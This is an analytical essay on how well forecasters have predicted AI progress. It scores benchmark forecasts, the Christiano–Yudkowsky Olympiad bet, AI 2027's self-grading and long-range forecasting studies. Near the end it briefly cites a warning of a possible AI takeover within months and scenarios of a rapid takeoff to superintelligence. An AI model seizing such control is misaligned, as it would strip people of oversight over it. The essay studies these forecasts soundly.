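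The experts expected even slower progress after 2026. Their median date for an eight-hour time horizon was 2030, although a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027. The superforecasters expected faster progress on this question, with a median of 2028.

Another miss shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. The best four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a little luck can move a score by as much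 as experts expected from years of progress. Because the question concerns the highest score, luck tends to push the result up.

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have since risen slightly. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### A group that was nearly right about 2025

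Not every group of forecasters has underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
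| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's FrontierMath forecast was closer to the actual result than the expert panel's, even though the group forecast about half a year earlier. Most members found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI forecasting, so they probably followed the subject closely. Some may also have started from a higher figure, because the survey page listed a FrontierMath score of 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

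Within the group, people who expected human-level AI later did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the group's accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that it was right to expect human-level AI by 2030. Even this group, probably among the most bullish in the world, expected only about half the revenue that AI companies achieved.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared forecasts from a wider range of people over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

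That rule is generous because it accepts predictions that take three times as long as promised to come true. Most of the leaders' public statements also did not include probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier or logarithmic scores for them to compare with a superforecaster's.

Todd's choice of items also affected the comparison. He started with an article he had published in March 2025 and the forecasts he had later made for the panel, so he compared people mainly on subjects that had interested him. Most were benchmark scores and company revenues, which rose quickly. He mentions that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by the time he wrote. If he had included several such questions, the superforecasters would have looked better. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the organisers had fixed the questions before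 anyone knew the answers.

His account of his own errors is more informative than the ranking. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and by the end of 2025 he had adjusted. He reports that his forecasts then became more accurate.

### How early events make forecasts look too low

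*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes another reason for caution when scoring forecasts before their deadline. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 possible events a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and exactly ten of them will. If four have happened by 2026, someone who scores only the events with known outcomes will see that all four occurred despite forecasts of 10%. The forecasters' probabilities will look far too low, even though they are perfectly calibrated.

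Lehmann tested the effect of including forecasts whose deadlines have not passed, using 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after he collected the data, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. He recommends leaving out all such forecasts, even those whose outcomes are already known.

The tournament's Olympiad question is vulnerable to this problem. Participants forecast the year AI would win gold, and such a question resolves early only if the event happens early. The MATH and MMLU forecasts are safer evidence because they were for a fixed year, 2024.

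The panel's FrontierMath forecasts for 2027 and 2030 have already proved too low, because a record score can't fall. A forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline, so even if half of all forecasts for 2030 are too low and half are too high, only the low ones can be proved wrong in 2026. This asymmetry, Lehmann's effect, explains only part of the pattern, because most of the benchmark forecasts whose dates have passed were also too low.

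### Mathematics as a test case

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 people had solved one. Forecasters had predicted when AI would solve another, though the questions they answered differed slightly.

| Forecasters | Date | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
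|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| 17 people on Metaculus | Question opened in October 2024 | Solve a Millennium problem alone, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 |
| The panel's experts | August and September 2025 | Solve one or substantially help to | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

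Todd reports the first of these and says his own estimate was 7% by December 2027. The second comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), and the third from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on AI in science.

In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof took 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next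 day with several checking programs.

Whether the proof counts depends on how each question was worded. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That fits the panel's phrase "substantially assist" but not Metaculus's requirement that AI work alone. Some panellists had given low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 partly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize.

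Even so, nearly everyone was surprised. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 2054, about 30 years away, implies roughly a 4.5% chance in the first two years. The logarithmic penalty is 4.5 bits for that 4.5% and 3.3 bits for the panel's 10%. Todd names Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such a result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

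Measuring a discontinuity requires a trend, and the count of solved Millennium problems barely provides one. If the Navier-Stokes solution holds, the Riemann proof was the second Millennium solution of 2026. At a rate of one solution every 25 years, it came nearly 25 years early, which exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. But at that rate, any two solutions less than 15 years apart would count as a jump. The jump isn't robust, because only one earlier solution defines the trend. The count also tracks mathematics as a whole, and AI had no earlier record on it.

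Measures with more data show rapid progress. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the Olympiad, which sets problems for gifted teenagers, and scored 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026. Todd writes that by October it had solved hundreds of important open problems. That month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through the proof. Anyone following these results had at least a few weeks' warning that the full hypothesis might be within reach.

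A gradual rise in ability can also produce a sudden first success on a task that needs many steps in a row to go right. If a proof has 100 such steps, increasing the success rate on each from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 0.6% to 37%. In a real proof, a mathematician can notice a mistake and go back, but the example shows why a solved problem is a poor measure of how much a system has improved.

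The proof was therefore a surprise, but nobody has shown that it was a discontinuity in AI's mathematical ability. FrontierMath can't be used to show this, because a model that already scores 94% can't improve its score by much. A better test would use open problems that mathematicians had ranked by difficulty in advance. Progress would count as continuous if each model solved slightly harder problems than the last, and as discontinuous if one model solved problems far harder than its predecessor could.

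### Why repeated underestimates are weak evidence of jumps

Rare jumps and a faster trend should produce different patterns of forecast errors. Suppose a score rises by 10 points in nine years out of ten and by 110 in the other, for an average of 20 a year. A forecaster who predicts the average will be too high in nine years and far too low in the year of the jump. One who predicts the median, 10, will be right in every year except that one. If the score instead rises by 20 points every year and the forecaster keeps predicting 10, every forecast will be 10 points too low.

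The record for AI benchmarks looks more like the last case, though it is uneven. Minerva caused one very large miss, but forecasts for the following year were close. Since then, forecasts have been too low on many benchmarks, often by moderate amounts. Forecasters who expected the pace to return to its pre-2024 level would have made this kind of error, and Todd says he partly did. The recent misses are better evidence for a lasting change of rate than for a series of jumps.

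The misses, like the doubled pace at Anthropic, do little to help decide between gradual and sudden takeoff, because both camps expected AI to improve faster than most people thought. They are much stronger evidence against the view that AI would stall.

To look for discontinuities, organisers could publish a trend extrapolation next to each panel forecast, using only the data available on the day of the forecast. Scores above the panel's forecast but close to the trend would show that the panellists had been too cautious. Scores repeatedly far above both would be evidence of a break in the trend. On FrontierMath, both later scores were above the experts' forecasts but below the straight-line extrapolation in log odds.

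## Bets, scenarios and the records of people who forecast takeoff

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued about takeoff for years, but none of them has a long list of scored forecasts like those from the tournaments. Anyone who wants to compare their accuracy has to work from a few bets, old essays and debates. *AI 2027*, a more recent scenario, contains many dated predictions, and its authors have graded some of them.

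### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term question that they would forecast differently. They settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a gold by 2025 a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

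Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour (log₂ (16/8) = 1). Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and someone who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 would still favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit (log₂ (92/84) ≈ 0.13).

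Christiano's forecast of 8% earned a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% earned 0.71, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50%. Christiano's forecast was close to the experts' average in the 2022 tournament. A new play-money market on the same question stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. Yudkowsky's log score was 1.3 bits worse than that of a 40% forecast.

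Some readers thought even one bit was too much credit. One proposed a factor of about 1.05, since neither man had studied the Olympiad closely. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man rather than their theories of AI. A former juror for a similar contest added that specialised software might win gold in a lucky year. In 2015, for example, the five easiest problems included two in geometry and others of the kind a dedicated solver might handle.

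Christiano had also said in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. That implies he thought gold was 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not. To be consistent, he would have had to lower the 30% to about 28% if no AI won gold.

Yet he thought the bet had little bearing on his main argument for gradual progress, which concerns valuable fields where many people compete. Few people had invested in theorem-proving AI, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He still planned to change his mind if an AI won a gold medal, because that would suggest to him that engineering effort limits progress more than the steady growth of models does.

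### Why they found so little to bet on

Moving someone from a 1% belief in Yudkowsky's view to 50% would take enough evidence to multiply their odds by 99. Yudkowsky would have to win about seven independent bets like this one without losing any, and he and Christiano had trouble finding one.

Yudkowsky named three events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They were ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after the main danger from AI had passed. They disagreed about the third, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world was about to end. Christiano offered to concede early if, for instance, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the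 year before. He admitted this was still unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. This follows from Yudkowsky's belief that AI will have little economic effect until it suddenly becomes overwhelming. If he is right, the years before that will look much as they would on several other views.

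Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't settle their disagreement with past events either. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, should have surprised Christiano. Christiano estimated that its successor was about ten years ahead of the trend, enough to meet AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity. But he didn't count it against his view, since few people had worked on Go before. Without a forecast from before 2016, neither could show that the other was reinterpreting his theory.

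Christiano also mentions social drawbacks to betting. People who bet quickly often overlook an obvious reason they are wrong, and observers remember a loss longer than a win.

### Reviews of Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel (2022) examined Yudkowsky's older predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and argued that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other smart people who have spent a long time on the subject. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

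Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thinks this is very unlikely to happen, because AI companies have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, but he accepts that the prediction hasn't strictly failed yet.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Even if someone gets 80 out of 100 predictions right, a critic can still list 20 misses. Garfinkel later explained that he had formed his impression while reading old papers and mailing lists rather than by sampling the predictions systematically. He also wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

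Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who does groundbreaking work, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided large claims. He also thought hindsight makes Yudkowsky's early arguments seem easier to come up with than they were. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for that and still take his general view seriously.

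Garfinkel answered that an original thinker doesn't necessarily have accurate probabilities. Garfinkel has the stronger argument on takeoff. Yudkowsky deserves credit for making people consider a very fast takeoff, but that is no reason to prefer his probability for it to someone else's.

### What counts as a track record

A month before Garfinkel's review, the pseudonymous forum user Jotto999 (2022) made a more basic complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, that Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds slowly but didn't publish forecasts of his own. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. In this view, a real record needs clearly worded probability forecasts, registered in advance, and enough of them to rule out luck.

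Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky defended one of his remarks as a successful prediction. In April 2022 he had wondered aloud what the Metaculus forecast for AI would look like three years later, implying that the predicted date would move closer again, which it did within a month.

Another commenter, Eli Tyre, objected that if the forecast had stayed where it was, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it. The prediction was also easy to get right. One of the site's dates for general AI moved from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September and later back to 2038, so a five-year drop at some point in three years was likely whatever the truth about AI.

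Commenters did find a few items that could be scored. A public registry listed two bets that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. In one, he risked 1 unit to win 20. That bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above about 5%, so losing it is almost no evidence about his judgement.

### Hanson and Christiano by the same standard

Yudkowsky has claimed that events since 2008 support his views more than Hanson's, and on some points he is right. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world into a database by hand. He expected AI to be able to use Cyc before it could use ordinary human writing, and large language models proved him wrong. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts the dispute over Cyc among the easiest to judge.

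Hanson's method for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive has also done badly. He asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability in 20 years and extrapolated. One researcher answered 5% for reasoning by analogy, which implies 400 years from start to finish at a constant pace. In 2022, Christiano gave a language model ten problems of the kind she had studied, and it got nine right.

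Christiano judged that Hanson had done worse overall, but he didn't think Yudkowsky had clearly won. He said AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, which made a takeover by nine people in a basement look even less likely. Another commenter disagreed, noting that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2. Ten months after that comment, someone counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and the commenter accepted this as evidence against his view.

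Christiano's judgements need the same check. He wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky's expectation of a quick passage from mediocre to excellent human performance was "faring poorly across domains". In mathematics, AI took about three years to go from Minerva's 50% on contest problems to Olympiad gold. It helped prove the Riemann hypothesis 16 months later, in the November 2026 result that Williams reported. Neither man had set a threshold for deciding whether that is quick.

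| Forecast | Clear test | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | Partly | None | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: AI surpasses humans by 2020 | Partly | None | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yes | At least 16% | Happened |
| Christiano, 2021: Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yes | 8% | Happened |
| Christiano, 2022: hard takeoff | No | 30% | Open |
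| Hanson, 1998: economy doubles monthly within a century or so | Mostly | None | Open |
| Hanson, 2008: AI uses Cyc before ordinary writing | Mostly | None | Wrong |

None of the three has a track record by Jotto999's four conditions. Only the Olympiad forecasts meet the first three conditions, and one question can't meet the fourth. The table is also a small sample, and it is unrepresentative because critics supplied most of the failures. The table gives some reason to distrust precise dates from Yudkowsky and Hanson, but it can't show who is the better forecaster.

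### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a forecast that was easier to score. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI progress in detail, including a takeoff during 2027 from full automation of coding to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened.

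For each number in the scenario, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that events moved half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at publication and took about six months to reach $500 billion, a pace of roughly a third.

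Other measures varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Computing power mostly grew as fast as predicted. The time horizon for coding advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The grade for that item therefore depends on which curve counts as the forecast.

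Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged first within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then across categories. Weighting every prediction equally raised the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, which the project attributes to seven of the 15 predictions being about computing power.

An invented example with 15 predictions shows how the average depends on weighting. Suppose seven predictions, all about computing power, are on pace, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, are at 0.55 of the predicted pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55)/15 = 0.76. The average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55)/5 = 0.64.

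The authors' choice is reasonable, since seven related numbers aren't seven independent tests. But they published the method along with the result, after the outcomes were known, so a critic or an admirer could have chosen the average that suited them. In July 2026 the authors added that new data put the pace nearer 75%. This revises the 65% figure and matches the earlier mean over predictions only by coincidence.

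The authors also graded the scenario's descriptions of events and found most of them on track. These grades rely more on judgment. For example, readers questioned what the authors meant by models that companies update "frequently". The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the authors judged the real lead to be at most two months.

### Why these grades don't test the takeoff

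All the graded predictions were for 2025, and the takeoff in the scenario begins in 2027. Until then the scenario mostly extends existing trends, so someone who expected those trends to continue without any takeoff could have made nearly the same predictions about revenue, chips and benchmarks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the multiplier to change the forecast dates of the takeoff, not to test whether it would happen. At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both results assume that the takeoff will happen and that the same multiplier applies before and during it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

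The item most relevant to a takeoff was how much AI speeds up AI research. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the authors' own estimate of this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The AI Futures Project explains that it had set the starting point too high, before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. This shift from far behind to ahead in nine months may reflect real change, but it also shows how uncertain the estimates are.

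It is also unclear how far *AI 2027* was a forecast. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and others on the team expected a later date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that description, there was a four in five chance that progress would be slower than the scenario, so progress at 65% of its pace is not a failure.

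### Older scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a program playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

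This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, though he attached too few probabilities for anyone to calculate a Brier score. People also remember the forecast because it did well. If 50 people had each published a scenario with a 5% chance of looking this good by luck, the chance that at least one would look this good is 92%. Like the graded part of *AI 2027*, the forecast covers the years before any takeoff. Kokotajlo regards *AI 2027* as the more speculative of the two, since ordinary trends support only about two years of it.

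*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is a similar review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction it rated wrong was that freely available models would fade. The reviewer also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the grading later.

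### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times and has also changed its milestones. It defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher as one that could also replace the best human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
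| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The fourth row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed but that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. The large shift came three months later, and they now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *"I was seriously wrong"* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026).

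From METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. To make a new forecast, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. When they matched on the 1.7 figure alone, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

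Keeping the matching simulations assumes that the model was sound and an unlikely future had occurred, but the model itself may be wrong. Suppose someone had given it a 90% chance of being right and a rival model 10%, and that such a speed-up had a 4% chance under the first model and 40% under the rival. After the speed-up, the rival would be slightly more likely to be right, since 0.1 × 0.4 is more than 0.9 × 0.04. The authors looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion, so the simpler extrapolations deserve weight too.

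### When revising a forecast is good practice

Mowshowitz argues that many of the November revisions only corrected earlier failures to update. He notes that AI companies had already described their internal pace, and asks what people had expected METR to find. He also warns that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

His complaint matches a rule of probability that forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move. Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 50% next month should say 50% now. A long series of changes in one direction is therefore suspicious. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, so they don't show a steady drift in one direction, though the changing milestones make the comparison rough.

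There is also a limit on how much a forecast should move. If a good forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squared changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. From 30%, that is 0.21. A forecaster who moves between 30% and 50% ten times has a total of 0.4, nearly twice the average, before the event resolves. A single forecast can exceed the average by chance, so the test needs many questions.

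Forecasts can be revised often and still be scored fairly if every version stays on the record. Suppose an event happens after 20 months, and a forecaster gave it 30% for the first 12 months, 50% for the next six and 90% for the last two. The final forecast alone has a Brier score of 0.01, but the average over the 20 months is 0.37. Counting only the last version rewards forecasters for waiting until the answer is obvious, and letting them choose their best version is worse.

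The AI Futures Project publishes dated probability distributions, so others can score its revisions in this way as long as the definitions stay fixed. Many statements about takeoff are still too vague to score. For example, Christiano's November 2026 warning of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz summarises it, has a deadline but no probability, so it will be neither right nor wrong if nothing happens by the end of 2027.

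## Whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to takeoff claims

Forecasts about elections, chip prices and AI benchmarks resolve within months or a few years, so it is tempting to trust whoever does best on them about takeoff as well. That inference depends on four premises:

- Near-term questions and takeoff questions require the same skill.
- The process behind the past results will stay much the same.
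- The scored results are numerous and mostly independent of one another.
- People with rival views of takeoff gave different forecasts for those results.

Someone who forecast rain well in spring will probably forecast it well in summer too, because the task and the physics stay the same, there are dozens of results to judge them by, and weaker forecasters give noticeably different probabilities. Each of these premises is harder to defend for inferring accuracy about takeoff from accuracy on near-term questions.

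### Forecasts made 10 and 25 years ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence that people can forecast ten or more years ahead, but learned little from past attempts. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Most forecasters gave no probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, which had some of the same problems. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these problems, but the majority of its questions were about events only one to six months ahead.

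Better evidence has since come from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The table gives Brier scores for experts on each subject, other highly educated forecasters, and two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other assigns every country the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

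| Forecast | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

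The nuclear experts forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage over any time span, and errors about borders grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear powers. An advantage on near-term questions can therefore last for decades, but whether experts have one depends on the subject.

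The study is small, and its design favoured the forecasters. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan's 1998 tests counted toward the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so short- and long-range accuracy partly depended on the same event. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They accept that a sceptic could attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period. A fast takeoff would be a sudden change in a turbulent period.

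A good short-range forecast can become a poor long-range one if the forecaster extends it badly. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening in the next five years should give it a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) over 25 years, if the risk stays constant. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this rule requires, although the nuclear experts came closest to it. For AI, the risk probably isn't constant, which makes it even harder to extend a forecast from five years to 25.

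### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to test whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run views to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

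Once 38 of the short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI late forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it soon.

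Nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, so the institute could compare accuracy on near-term questions only with people's beliefs about 2100. Its results therefore don't show that forecasting skill fades over long periods. If the most accurate people had been much less worried than the rest, someone who thinks near-term accuracy carries over to long-range questions would have had a reason to worry less. As it is, even that person has no reason to worry more or less.

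The comparison could also have missed a weak relationship, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest that would be statistically significant among 169 people.

The 1997 nuclear forecasts present the same difficulty. The experts gave lower probabilities than the non-experts for a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 10 or 25 years, and so far they have scored better. But both groups gave almost the same probability for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 (40% and 42%), so knowing which group is more skilled doesn't help estimate the risk by 2097.

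### How well AI systems forecast ordinary events

Researchers can use AI forecasters to study whether accuracy in one subject carries over to another, because these systems have improved quickly on ordinary questions and can be asked about almost anything. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 automatically generated questions, drawn from prediction platforms and from economic and other data series.

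The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which depend more on judgement about one-off events. The comparison is inexact because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since.

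A direct contest between bots and professional forecasters had a similar result. In early 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots, most entered by outside developers, forecast on 297 scored questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

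Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters, disputes how much these results show. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions from prediction platforms, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from databases. It also questions whether the AI systems are forecasting independently or largely copying market prices. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but copying would matter here because there is no well-tested market on takeoffs for a system to copy.

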